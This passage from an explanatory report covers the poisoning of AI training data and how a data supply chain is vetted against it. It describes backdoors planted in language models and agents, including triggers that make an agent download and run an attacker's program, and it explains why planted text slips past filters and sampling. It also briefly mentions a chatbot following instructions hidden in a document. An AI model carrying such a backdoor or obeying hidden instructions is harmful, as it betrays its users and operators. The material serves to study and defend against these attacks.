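The best-known suspected case of that kind involves the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation*, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* described a coordinated attempt by the network to get AI models to repeat Russian propaganda. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, later found that popular chatbots cited websites associated with the network.

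Those citations are a problem for users, but they are weak evidence that training data was poisoned. Many chatbots search the web while they answer, so a chatbot that cites a Pravda page may have just found it that way. A better test would be to turn off search and check whether the model still repeats the network's claims. Even if it did, it would be unclear how much the model had learned from these sites and how much from others that carried the same stories.

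ExecutiveGov also describes experiments in which researchers hid instructions in a document and a chatbot followed them when it processed the document. This attack is closer to evasion than to poisoning.

Some people openly want to poison training data. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who call for flooding the web with misleading material to make future models less useful. Artists already use a tool called Nightshade, which makes their pictures harder for AI systems to learn from through changes that people hardly notice. These efforts are good evidence of motive, but TechRadar reports no measured effect on a commercial model. It also notes that companies filter their data long before training, which makes poisoning harder than it sounds.

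Nobody knows how often poisoning happens. The shortage of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that it is rare, because backdoors are hard to notice and a victim may mistake a triggered one for an ordinary malfunction. Because real attacks are so hard to detect, nobody can infer how common they are from successful laboratory attacks either. An attacker also has to wait, perhaps for many months, to find out whether a developer collected the poisoned documents and whether they had any effect, and may decide to spend the time stealing a password instead.

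### Later training and larger models

The models in the main 250-document experiment had only been pretrained, while the public normally uses models that have also been post-trained. Souly and colleagues state that they did not show a backdoor surviving realistic post-training. In their smaller experiments, further training mostly weakened the backdoors. More pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor in Pythia, and fine-tuning on German questions with English answers nearly eliminated it.

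That second test was rather favourable to the defender, because the researchers knew that the planted behaviour was a switch to German and trained the model specifically to answer in English. They meant this as a stand-in for safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. The comparison works fairly well for a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, but less well for an unusual behaviour that nobody thought to train against.

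Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) obtained a more worrying result in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They studied agents, which are language models that carry out tasks on a computer by issuing commands. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, up to 0.1% of them poisoned, and then post-trained the models on clean data in several stages. The poison was meant to make the models issue a command that would download and run an attacker's program.

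In the most successful version, the trigger was something that could occur naturally in a user's request. After all the clean training, the smallest model issued the command on 13.1% of the test prompts, the middle one on 51.9% and the largest on 92.7%. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the largest model issued the command on only 10.5%. Without a trigger, the poisoned models almost never issued the command, and they scored within a point of clean models on general benchmarks.

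Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 tries at each prompt and counted a success if any one of them produced the command, so these percentages don't measure the chance that a single request goes wrong. They argue that this is fair because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times. The attack also used far more than 250 documents, since a share of 0.1% came to about half a million. When the team cut this to 2,500 documents, with the rare string as the trigger, the largest model issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, again with 32 tries at each. That result comes from a single training run, and a run with twenty times as much poison produced only 0.8%, so figures this small are partly noise.

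Hu and colleagues cite the 250-document paper by Souly and colleagues as evidence that poisoning in pretraining survives later training. They seem to have misread it on this point, since Souly and colleagues report that their pretraining attacks did not persist. The evidence for survival has to come from other work, including Hu's own experiment.

Studies also disagree about how a model's size affects whether planted behaviour survives later training. In Hu's experiment, the larger models kept more of the backdoor. Graf and colleagues found the reverse when they planted a preference for one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. After fine-tuning on clean instructions, a model with 65 million parameters retained about 40% of the effect, and one with 709 million retained less than 15%. Both results could be right. A preference between companies affects a model's everyday answers,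 which later training can reshape, whereas a triggered command may persist because nothing in the later training resembles it. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by planting both behaviours in the same models.

Larger models also seem easier to corrupt when attackers poison fine-tuning data. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that it took fewer poisoned examples to backdoor a model of 7 billion parameters than one of 1.5 billion, though with at most four runs per setting.

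The experiment that used 250 documents to put a backdoor into language models stopped at 13 billion parameters, though ExecutiveGov reported that the method could work on a model "of any size". Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code. Hu and colleagues expect the largest commercial models, which are orders of magnitude bigger than theirs, to be at least as vulnerable, but they could not afford to check. That would require planting documents in the pretraining data of a model of that size and then taking it through a company's full post-training, which would be expensive even for the company.

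## How is a data supply chain vetted, step by step?

Since a few hundred planted documents can be enough, a company gains little by keeping the bad share of its data small and has to control what gets in. In May 2025, the NSA and its partners published detailed, non-binding AI data security guidance on how to do this. *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), the announcement from CISA, an American cyber security agency, recommends the guidance to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure.

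The guidance lists ten general practices and then further measures for each kind of risk, so readers have to work out the order for themselves. The company with the malware detector would need to do roughly the following:

1. List every source of data.
2. Approve or refuse each source.
3. Record where each file came from and what people did to it.
4. Fix the version with a hash.
5. Have the supplier sign it.
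6. Hold new data apart until someone has checked it.
7. Filter it and inspect a sample.
8. Control who can change it.
9. Keep the records needed to trace a source and remove it later.

The list of sources and the holding area don't appear in the guidance as separate steps, but much of its other advice depends on them.

### Choosing the sources

The list should cover everything that can change the model: the threat-intelligence platforms, the files from customers' machines, the labels, and any ready-made model the company starts from, since the data used to train that model also affects the new one. Drawing up the list tends to expose sources that nobody decided to use, such as a folder of test programs that an engineer downloaded two years ago. The list doesn't show who is behind each source, because a platform is a single entry no matter how many strangers upload to it.

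Someone then has to approve or refuse each source. The NSA and its partners advise using only authoritative sources "to the extent possible", which is of little help to a company that relies on strangers' uploads. Such a company would do better to set conditions on how it uses each source than to simply accept or refuse it. It could accept anonymous uploads as examples of malware but take harmless examples only from publishers it knows. That would make the attack by Severi and colleagues much harder, since it relied on planting harmless programs, but the company would lose many of the obscure programs that a good detector has to recognise.

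Each approval should also have an expiry date, because a web domain can change hands and a reliable supplier can start buying from a careless one.

### A record that nobody can quietly rewrite

The guidance recommends logging the path that data takes and keeping the log in a signed, append-only ledger, to which people can add entries but in which they cannot alter old ones undetected. One common design links the entries by hash. If H is the hash function and eₙ the nth entry, the company stores beside it

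hₙ = H(eₙ, hₙ₋₁).

Each hash therefore depends on its entry and on the hash before it. If an employee later changes the supplier's name in entry 40, h₄₀ and every hash after it will change, and anyone who kept a copy of one of those hashes will notice. An insider who controls the whole ledger could recompute all the hashes, so the company should regularly give the latest one to somebody outside.

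The NSA and its partners want a new entry in the record each time someone permanently alters an item, for example by cropping a picture. For the detector, that would include unpacking an archive or correcting a label. Such a record partly addresses NCC Group's worry about finding a few bad files among many, because once the company has one suspect file, it can look up the supplier and find everything else that supplier provided.

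The ledger preserves false entries as well as true ones, though. If the first entry names a software publisher as the source of a file that came from a forum, every later entry builds on that mistake.

### Hashes and signatures

The guidance recommends "checksums and cryptographic hashes" together, but they offer different protection. A simple checksum catches a damaged download, although an attacker can easily make another file with the same checksum. Nobody knows how to do that with a good cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256. MD5, an older function still in wide use, is stronger than a simple checksum but weaker than SHA-256. An attacker can prepare a harmless file and a harmful one that share an MD5 hash, submit the harmless one for approval, and replace it with the harmful one afterwards.

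A hash also doesn't show who changed a file, and if the company stores the hash beside the file, an intruder can replace both. A digital signature addresses both problems. The supplier uses a secret key to turn the file's hash into a signature. Anyone with the supplier's public key can check that the signature matches the file, but cannot produce a new one. According to the guidance, the original data should be signed, and whoever revises it should sign the revision. It encourages organisations to use certificate authorities, which vouch for who owns a key, and signature methods that would withstand attacks by a quantum computer.

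Signatures stop impostors from posing as a supplier, but they don't help if the supplier is careless or has lost control of its secret key. When a threat-intelligence platform signs its daily feed, it confirms that the feed is its own but learns nothing about the people who uploaded the files.

How well both tools work depends largely on when the company starts using them. Suppose it receives a clean program on Monday and records a hash that begins 7c1e. On Tuesday an intruder adds a trigger to the stored copy. Before the next training run, the company computes the hash again, gets one that begins e940, and stops. The NSA and its partners recommend this kind of check on the database before every training run. If the check fails, the company should abort the run and audit the whole database for other changes.

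Now suppose that, as with the hospital's program earlier, the author had already added the trigger, on Sunday. The hash that the company records on Monday is the hash of the poisoned file, and it will match on Tuesday, before training and at every audit afterwards. If f is the file on Monday and f′ the file at some later date, the check is whether

H(f′) = H(f),

and with a good hash function this holds only if f′ = f. Whether f was fit to learn from doesn't enter into it. The supplier's signature passes as well, because the supplier signed the file with the trigger already inside.

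### Checking new files before they go in

The company therefore has to check a file's content before accepting it into its approved data. The guidance calls for verifying a dataset "as much as possible" before ingesting it. The company would put new files in separate storage that its training programs cannot read. Leaving them there for a few weeks would also give the anti-virus engines time to correct mistaken first verdicts, but malware can spread in days, and a detector whose training data was always weeks behind would protect customers less well.

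The guidance also says that organisations should not store suspicious data. This keeps the data out of training, but it also means losing evidence. A sealed archive of rejected files would let an investigator look for other files by the same person.

The NSA and its partners suggest filtering data by using software to find statistically unusual items and by removing duplicates and near-duplicates. They recommend repeating this cleaning before every training or fine-tuning run. Removing near-duplicates might have helped in the VirusTotal incident, which involved many variants of one ransomware file. The agencies call filtering in general "a best-effort endeavor" and say that it is impractical for now to prescribe precise methods. A filter is unlikely to catch a planted file that looks ordinary.

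People can also inspect a random sample, and some arithmetic shows what this can achieve. If a share p of the files is bad, the chance that a sample of n files contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Sampling is good at finding careless errors but poor at finding files planted by a careful attacker. An accidental fault that affects 5% of the files has a more than 99% chance of appearing in a sample of 100. If an attacker has planted 3,000 files among 30 million, or 0.01%, a sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including at least one. The company would need to inspect about 30,000 files to raise that chance to 95%, and the analyst would still have to recognise the planted file, which is a harmless program with a correct label.

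As one remedy, the guidance recommends adding more clean data so that the model "forgets" the poisoned examples, provided that these are few. But the 250-document experiment, which Souly and colleagues published later the same year, showed that dilution does little against a backdoor.

### Controlling changes and undoing mistakes

Once the data is in storage, protecting it is ordinary computer security. The guidance covers access controls that match the sensitivity of the data, encryption in storage and in transit, and secure erasure of old drives. These measures stop an intruder, or a former employee whose password still works, but not someone who has permission to change the data. The company can make it harder for that person to tamper with the data by requiring a second person to approve each change.

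The company has to remove data when it learns, say in June, that one of its feeds has been bad since March. It has to find every file from that feed, every altered copy, and every version of the detector that trained on them. Deleting the files doesn't change a detector that has already trained on them, so the company must also retrain without them or go back to a version from before March. It needs the earlier records to identify that version.

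The NSA and its partners accept that a company may need to delete old material. The company can do this without changing an append-only ledger by erasing the file and keeping the ledger entry with the file's hash. The hash also lets the company recognise the same file if somebody submits it again.

An outsider who wants to know whether a company really follows the procedure can ask for a record from each step and try a small test on it:

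| Step | Record to ask for | Test |
|---|---|---|
| List of sources | The list, with who can contribute to each source | Pick twenty training files and look for their sources on the list |
| Approval | Written decisions with dates | Ask which sources the company has refused; if none, approval may be a formality |
| Provenance | Ledger entries | Follow one file back from the training set to its supplier |
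| Hash | Dated list of hashes | Recompute a random selection |
| Signature | Signatures and public keys | Get the key from the supplier directly and check them |
| Holding area | Times of arrival and release | Look for files that entered training before anyone had checked them |
| Filter and sample | Filter rules, rejection rates, test results | Slip in known bad files and count how many the company catches |
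| Access | Accounts that can change data, log of changes | Compare the accounts with the current staff list |
| Removal | Which model trained on which version of the data | Ask the company to remove one source as an exercise |

Most of these tests show that the company did what it says it did. Only the test that uses known bad files measures whether a check works, and only against the kinds of bad files the tester thought of.

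### Data from the open web

Web data makes several of the steps harder, and the guidance gives different advice for different ways of collecting it.

Curated lists of web addresses, such as the image collections LAION-2B and COYO-700M, are vulnerable to split-view poisoning, in which an attacker buys expired domains on the list and replaces the images. The NSA and its partners estimate that enough domains for an effective attack would cost roughly $1,000 in many cases, and as little as $60 for COYO-700M. They recommend publishing a hash of each image so that downloaders can discard any that don't match. The curator should also download the images again from time to time and investigate any that have changed. Strict matching will also reject images that a website has merely compressed, and the collection will shrink every year.

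Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages twice a month at known times, so an attacker can edit a page just before it is copied and count on volunteers not correcting it in time. The guidance suggests copying the pages in random order, or freezing edits long enough for somebody to review them. Under both measures, a malicious edit must go uncorrected for longer to get into the data, but they don't help if the edit looks fine to a human reviewer.

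Data crawled from the web has no curator and no original version to hash. The guidance suggests trusting an item, for example a picture with its caption, only if it appears on many different websites. This would stop an attacker with one website, but a network of sites that all publish the same story, such as the Pravda network, might well pass the test. The test would also exclude a true fact that only one specialist has written about. The agencies recommend that organisations without the resources for proper checks avoid crawled data until a better system of trust exists, which would rule it out for many small developers.

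### Certificates from suppliers

Under the guidance, buyers should "strongly consider" requiring anyone who provides a dataset or model to formally certify that it is free from "known compromised data". Curators of web data should certify, to the best of their ability, that a dataset contained nothing malicious or inaccurate on the day they published it.

The word "known" weakens the certificate, because a supplier can sign it honestly without ever having looked for poisoned files, and looking hard may turn up something that prevents the supplier from signing. The certificate, a first-party statement, still has some use in a dispute, because a buyer can hold the supplier to it if the supplier turns out to have known. Elsewhere in the document, the NSA and its partners suggest that suppliers describe their filtering methods and provide evidence, such as test results, that the methods work.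 This is better because a buyer can examine that claim and a rival supplier can try to do better.

### When the supplier holds the data

A hospital that buys the finished detector never sees the training files. GCSCC's *AI Supply Chain*, a page from a cyber security research centre at Oxford University, notes that an organisation's exposure depends on whether it trains a model itself, runs one somebody else trained, or sends queries to a supplier's model. In the last two cases, the buyer relies largely on documents and its contract.

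*Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (Powell and Oswald, 2024), written at the Alan Turing Institute, introduces a form designed for intelligence and security agencies that buy AI from outside suppliers. The form is called a system card because it describes the entire product, including the parts around the model. Ideally, the supplier and buyer fill it in together, and others in the agency then assess it.

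The third of the card's six parts covers the supply chain. It records which organisation carried out each stage of development and whom to contact there. It also records what data the supplier trained the system on, where the data came from, how it has changed since and whether anyone has audited it, with links to the full datasets if possible. The buyer can attach reports of visits to the supplier's premises and questionnaires about whether the supplier collected the data legally and ethically.

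This is far more specific than the tenth question in the 2017 white paper. Powell and Oswald criticised earlier forms for mixing claims with evidence, and their template has a column for the evidence. The template is less detailed on tampering. A government official had told them that existing model cards don't "tell you how you defended the data against poisoning". They responded with a section on security. Its suggested evidence includes compliance with standards, reports of simulated attacks and plans for storing data, but no item mentions poisoning by name.

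Suppliers may refuse to answer because of trade secrets or fear of copyright claims. Powell and Oswald therefore recommend writing the buyer's rights into the contract. The contract could allow the buyer or an independent third party to carry out audits and spot-checks, if necessary in a setting that keeps the supplier's secrets confidential. It could also require evidence of where datasets came from, and dated copies of the system so that investigators can examine the version that caused harm. If a supplier still refuses, the buyer fills in the answers it can and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Powell and Oswald ask whether a supplier's silence about its data should itself count as a warning sign, but they don't settle the question.

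An intelligence agency has more bargaining power than a hospital. A single hospital is unlikely to get a site visit written into a contract for anti-virus software, but a hospital association buying for hundreds of members might.

The template is based on 28 interviews and a workshop with 11 industry representatives in 2023. Powell and Oswald illustrated it with hypothetical cases and recommended that agencies try it on real purchases. They also warned that a completed card can become a rubber stamp and give a false sense of security. The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security*, an entry in the British government's catalogue of assurance techniques, describes its attention to data provenance as an improvement on tools written for organisations that develop their own systems.

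*Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a follow-up, though it concerns the assurance market more than the form itself. Drawing on 15 interviews, it reports that one British intelligence organisation now has well-established practices of its own for reviews, provenance and audits, and uses outside tools only for certain specialist tests. The signals intelligence agency GCHQ has released Bailo, software that stores models together with their cards and puts each card through a technical and a policy review. Buyers elsewhere in defence and policing rely more on outsiders, who often have limited access to training data. The sector also lacks a certification scheme to help buyers tell good assurance firms from bad ones.

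### What auditors have found in public datasets

Outsiders can rarely examine a company's private data, but anyone can examine a public dataset. The results of examining public datasets don't suggest that their curators or users followed the steps above.

In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) audited 1,858 text datasets from 44 collections that developers use for fine-tuning. They focused on licences, which set the terms on which a dataset's creators let others use it. For each dataset, they gathered every licence listed in the accompanying paper and on Hugging Face and GitHub, two sites where developers share datasets and code. An annotator then looked for a licence that the creators had given to the data itself and not just to its code. The team sorted the licences by what they allowed and applied the strictest where a dataset had several.

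More than 70% of the datasets on the two sites had no specified licence. The team reduced this to about 30% by checking the dataset authors' own statements. Of the Hugging Face licences analysed, 66% belonged in a different use category from the one listed on the site, and the site's version was often more permissive than the authors had intended. Mahari and colleagues blame much of the confusion on repackaging. Practitioners combine datasets into collections, others combine those collections, and information gets lost each time. One collection in the audit contained 450 datasets.

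The audit was designed to find these faults in provenance records. The team relied on what authors reported about their own data and did not search the examples for tampering, so a poisoned dataset with a clear and correct licence would have passed. The findings still matter for security because curators who lose track of a licence, which is usually a line of text, have probably not recorded who wrote each example. The figures are from 2023, and record-keeping may have improved since.

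The other well-known audit examined the content of LAION-5B, a list of 5.8 billion web addresses of pictures with captions, compiled by the German non-profit LAION. Developers trained the image generator Stable Diffusion on parts of it. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched it for child sexual abuse material at the Stanford Internet Observatory. He compared cryptographic hashes of the pictures with hashes of known illegal images, which finds exact copies. He also used PhotoDNA, whose perceptual hashes stay similar when somebody resizes or slightly edits a picture. He then searched for pictures that resembled the known ones and ran classifiers to find new candidates.

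He found many hundreds of known illegal images, along with suspected new ones that outside organisations then verified. One of these organisations, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, validated the findings, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023). Axios also reported that developers had been pointing out some of the images in online forums since April of that year, eight months before the audit appeared.

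LAION withdrew the dataset and spent months cleaning it. LAION (2024) reported that it had compared its pictures and links with Thiel's hashes and more than 16 million from child protection organisations, and had removed 2,236 links, including 1,008 from the Stanford report. LAION describes this total as an upper limit because many of the links were probably dead. But the limit applies only to material that those organisations already knew about, and LAION matched exact hashes, which miss resized pictures.

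LAION had computed its hashes in March 2023, after the study by Carlini and colleagues, to stop anyone from slipping false pictures into the dataset. The illegal pictures were already there, so LAION recorded their hashes along with all the others, and a downloader who checked one of these pictures against the list would have found a match. This is a real case of the file poisoned on Sunday, although nobody has suggested that these pictures were an attack. LAION later used the same hashes to find and remove the links to the illegal pictures without opening any of them.

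Thiel told 404 Media, a technology news site, that anyone who had already downloaded the full dataset had illegal images unless they had taken extraordinary measures. LAION published a cleaned list of links so that others could compare it with their old list and delete whatever was missing from the new one. It had also removed tens of millions of other links, mostly for suspicious content, so the comparison would not reveal which few led to illegal images.

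LAION had filtered the dataset for this material before releasing it, and concluded afterwards that current filters alone were not reliable enough. The exact matches worked because child protection organisations had been collecting hashes of known images for years. A similar list of poisoned training files would be much less useful, since an attacker can create new files for every attack.

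## Does checking find deliberately planted data?

Checking can find planted data that looks odd or makes up a large share of a small dataset. It is much less likely to find a few hundred ordinary-looking documents in a language model's training text, so finding nothing is weak evidence that the text is clean.

### Reading a sample

By the earlier sampling formula, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the malware company had to inspect about 30,000 files for a 95% chance of drawing a planted one. Web text is far worse. In the experiment by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. That is a share of the text, but it will do as a share of the documents if poisoned and clean ones are about equally long. The sample needed for a 95% chance is then

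n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000016) ≈ 1.9 million documents,

where ln is the natural logarithm. At a minute per document, one person would need about 31,000 hours, or more than fifteen years of full-time work.

A sample of that size would contain three poisoned documents on average, and the reviewer would still have to recognise one. A reviewer who recognises only one in ten would need a sample ten times larger, about 19 million documents. In the experiment, each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then gibberish. A careful reader might find that suspicious, or might take it for a page that had downloaded badly. A comment that praises Boeing over Airbus, like those in the study by Graf and colleagues, would not look suspicious.

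### A hundred thousand false alarms

A program can read every document, which removes the problem of sampling but creates another. Suppose that 250 documents in a collection of 100 million are poisoned. A filter catches 90% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. It will flag

0.9 × 250 = 225 poisoned documents, and
0.001 × 99,999,750 ≈ 100,000 harmless ones.

Only about one flagged document in 445 is poisoned, although the filter is right about 99.9% of all documents. The false-alarm rate would have to be extraordinarily low before most of the flags were correct:

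| Harmless documents wrongly flagged | Number of false alarms | Poisoned share of all flagged documents |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 5 million | 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.1% | about 100,000 | 1 in 445 |
| 0.001% | about 1,000 | 1 in 5 |
| 0.0002% | about 200 | just over half |

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) acknowledges the same difficulty for its detector, which looks for poisoned documents in the collections that some chatbots search when answering. The paper recommends treating the detector's alerts as candidates for further investigation.

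The malware company is better off because planted files make up a larger share of its data. The same filter would flag 2,700 of the 3,000 planted files and about 30,000 harmless ones, so about one in twelve flagged files would be planted. A team of analysts could check these 33,000 or so files if they had a way to tell which ones were planted.

The harm from false alarms depends on what the company does with the flagged documents. If it wants to find the culprit, it must rule out 100,000 harmless documents. If it deletes everything flagged, it loses 0.1% of its text, and 25 poisoned documents remain. The attack by Souly and colleagues failed with 100 documents, so deletion would probably have stopped it. An attacker who expected the filter could plant 2,500 documents to get 250 past it, but that would take ten times the work.

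All of this assumes that the filter catches 90% of the poisoned documents. Its success depends on how the planted text differs from the rest, and each kind of filter relies on a different guess about that difference.

### Looking for odd text

The simplest filters look for outliers, on the assumption that planted text is unusual. A common measure is perplexity, or how hard the text is to predict. Other filters use a classifier that grades writing quality, or a program that learns what normal examples look like and flags the exceptions.

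These filters work when the attacker has not tried to disguise the planted text. *Winter Soldier* (2025) describes a way to teach a model a secret response that never appears in the training text, so a search for that response would find nothing. But the researchers had not tried to make the planted texts look natural. The texts looked strange, and an off-the-shelf quality classifier marked every one as low quality.

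Checking works much worse when the planted text reads like the rest of the data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors, and a language model that judged the quality of each example, on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 harmless ones from a dataset of mathematics problems. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples, which were ordinary, on-topic pairs of questions and answers. The test favoured the defender because the poisoned share of the data, about 2%, was relatively high.

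Poisoned text can even look more normal than clean text. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) studied attackers who offer training data and promise it will raise a model's score on a benchmark, a standard test of ability. The poisoned examples had lower perplexity than the clean ones on all three benchmarks. A filter that removed high-perplexity examples, limited to flagging 5% of the clean data, caught 2.8% of the poisoned examples for one benchmark and none of those that used a semantic trigger. That limit is generous, since a 5% false-alarm rate would mean deleting 5 million harmless documents from the collection of 100 million.

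Developers of language models already filter web text for quality, but they do it to improve their models rather than to catch planted data. In the study by Graf and colleagues, 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with their natural comments, a difference the researchers did not consider significant. The filters removed most of the planted comments because they removed most pages of either kind. A further step that deleted duplicate documents did not change how many planted comments survived, probably because each comment was on a different page.

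The warning by Marcks von Würtemberg and Lewis that data within the permitted range may be impossible to sanitise has therefore held up fairly well for text. A filter for unusual text is still worth running because it takes few resources, some attackers are careless, and some attacks, such as planting gibberish, are hard to disguise.

### Looking inside a model

Other checks examine how a model processes an example rather than how the example reads. The assumption is that an example with a hidden purpose leaves an unusual pattern in the model's internal values, even if the text seems normal. Early methods, from 2018 and 2019, grouped examples by the internal activity they produced and looked for a suspicious cluster. Researchers designed many of them for images or for systems that sort items into categories.

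Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, adapted the idea to the fine-tuning of language models. For each training example, they calculate the gradient, which is the set of small changes that learning from this example would make to the model's weights. They use only part of the model's final layer to save time. The gradient is a large table of numbers, and a standard technique breaks it down into separate directions of change, each with a strength. The method keeps the 16 strongest directions and divides each strength by their total to get shares p₁ to p₁₆. It then computes the entropy,

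H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₁₆ log p₁₆) / log 16.

H is close to 0 when one direction dominates and equals 1 when all 16 are equally strong. Zhao and colleagues argue that a clean example mostly reinforces what the model already does, so its changes are concentrated, while a poisoned example has to teach both the normal task and the link between trigger and response, which spreads the changes out. The method flags examples with a high H. To choose the cut-off, it plots the scores of the whole dataset and looks for a valley between a peak of low scores and a peak of high ones.

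The method was tested on a model with 7 billion parameters, using four question-answering datasets and four kinds of trigger, including one written in the style of the Bible. By default, a tenth of the examples were poisoned. The filter caught every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger, and a model trained on the remaining data never gave the attacker's response.

In exchange, the method raised many false alarms. On one of the datasets, the reported scores imply that roughly 45% of the flagged examples were harmless, which is about 9% of all the clean data. An older method, GraCeFul, raised hardly any false alarms on that dataset but missed about 11% of the poisoned examples. The attack still failed there, presumably because removing most of the poisoned examples left too few to teach the behaviour.

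The method probably wouldn't work on web text used for pretraining, and Zhao and colleagues don't claim that it would. The lowest poisoned share they report handling is 1%, which is 4,000 times the share in the collection of 100 million documents. With so few poisoned documents, the plot would have no second peak and therefore no valley to find. The method would then use a preset cut-off, and even a small false-alarm rate would produce far more false alarms than true detections. Computing time is less of an obstacle. At the reported 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, checking 100 million examples one at a time would take between 23 and 58 days. Web documents would probably take longer because they are usually longer than quiz questions, but a company could split the work among many machines.

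### Measuring what an item does

A more direct approach is to ask how the model would change without a given item. If A(D) is the model's performance after training on dataset D, the effect of item i is

A(D) − A(D without i).

A company could delete the training items that make the model worse. Measuring each item's effect exactly requires retraining the model without that item, so practical methods estimate the effect instead.

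A backdoor undermines the calculation in two ways. It leaves ordinary performance unchanged, so A has to include a test with the trigger, and the company doesn't know the trigger. And if 250 documents produce the same behaviour, removing one leaves 249 that still do, so each document seems to have almost no effect.

Clarke and colleagues found that clean examples can strengthen a backdoor. They conclude that judging examples in isolation can underestimate what a model will learn from a dataset. A company that tests a new supplier's batch by training a small model on it alone could therefore approve a batch that does harm when combined with the rest of the training data.

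*SCOUT* (2025) trains a temporary model on part of the data and measures how strongly each word pushes the model towards a particular answer. A trigger should consistently push towards the same answer, even if it fits naturally into the sentence. The company removes the suspicious examples, discards the temporary model and trains the real one. This makes fine-tuning take 19% to 32% longer, which is manageable. The method needs a fixed set of possible answers, so it suits a spam filter but not a chatbot.

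Other methods use the model's loss on each example, which is the penalty for wrong answers that training tries to reduce. Some researchers have suggested deleting examples with a high loss, because they expect a model to learn its normal task faster than the poison. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tried this on 10,000 examples, 1% of them poisoned to make a model refuse certain requests. Deleting the half of the data with the highest loss removed 48% of the poisoned examples, about the same as deleting half at random. The paper's explanation is that refusing is easier to learn than answering.

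*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* found the opposite of what the theory predicts. After two passes through the data, practically every poisoned example had a lower loss than every clean one. A filter that deleted low-loss examples would have caught nearly all the poison in that test, but it would have done no better than chance against the refusal attack. A company that doesn't know which attack it faces therefore can't tell whether to delete the high-loss or the low-loss examples.

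Tracing works much better once somebody has seen the bad behaviour. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) fine-tuned models on 5,000 examples, 5% of which taught the model to change the tone of its answer when a prompt began with "TY". Given a prompt that triggered the behaviour, the paper's method identified the responsible examples with nearly 100% precision. Several existing gradient-based methods did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar. This partly answers NCC Group's worry about finding the needle in the haystack, although 5,000 examples is a small dataset. The method is useful for investigating an incident, but would not help a company that hasn't noticed one.

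### Training on separate portions

The last approach limits the effect of planted data without having to find it. The company splits its data into separate portions, trains one model on each, and decides every answer by a vote among the models. A planted item is in only one portion, so it can corrupt only one vote.

This gives a mathematical guarantee. Let V₁ be the number of votes for the winning answer and V₂ the number for the runner-up. The worst that an attacker can do with one altered item is to take a vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. The answer is therefore safe against any k altered items if

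V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1.

Suppose 500 models vote, with 400 for one answer and 60 for the second most popular. The gap is 340, so k can be as high as 169. If 169 votes switched from the first answer to the second, the count would be 231 to 229, and the original answer would still win. This calculation doesn't require knowing which items are poisoned, what the trigger is or how clever the attacker was.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, extended this method from systems that choose a label to language models that write text. In their largest test, a model had to choose the right software tool for a request. They split 50,000 examples into 500 portions of 100 and, on each portion, fine-tuned a copy of a model with about 1 billion parameters. For the median request, an attacker would have needed to alter at least 249 examples,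 or 0.5% of the data, to make the system call a different tool. This is close to the maximum for 500 portions, since switching 250 votes is enough to overturn even a unanimous decision.

Each copy learns from 100 examples instead of 50,000, so the method should reduce accuracy. The 500 copies together chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the original model without fine-tuning. Ghitu and Wicker's accuracy comparison doesn't include one model trained on all 50,000 examples, which would show how much the splitting reduces accuracy. A version that took less computation, because it adjusted only the last three layers of each model, reached 54%, and its median guarantee fell to 163 altered examples.

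Running 500 models is also slow. On a single graphics processor, an answer took 150 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for the original model. A company could cut this to 0.3 seconds by running all 500 models at once on separate hardware.

The guarantee weakens when a model writes freely, because the copies may phrase the same answer differently and split the vote. Ghitu and Wicker also divided a dataset of human preferences between answers into 20 portions. With one altered example, the basic voting method could guarantee on average only the first six tokens of a small model's answer. With nine, the average fell to half a token. It was easier to guarantee that a particular harmful text would not appear.

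Splitting the data helped even where the guarantee no longer applied. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data with a known attack, the attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time against a single model and less than 6% of the time against 20 voting models. Every portion contained some poison, so voting alone cannot explain the drop. Each model saw only about a twentieth of the poisoned examples, which may have been too few to learn the behaviour well.

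Splitting the data this way would be impractical for pretraining. Protection against 250 planted documents requires at least 501 portions, each used to train a separate model. The largest model in the 250-document experiment had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. Divided into 501 portions, that data would provide about 520 million tokens per model. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for only 26 million parameters, so each model would be very weak.

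The company can use the method for fine-tuning alone, but then the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. All 500 copies in the tool experiment started from the same pretrained model, and a backdoor in that model could corrupt every vote at once. The company would have to search the finished model to find it. Ghitu and Wicker list triggered backdoors among the open problems.

### How to word a claim about vetting

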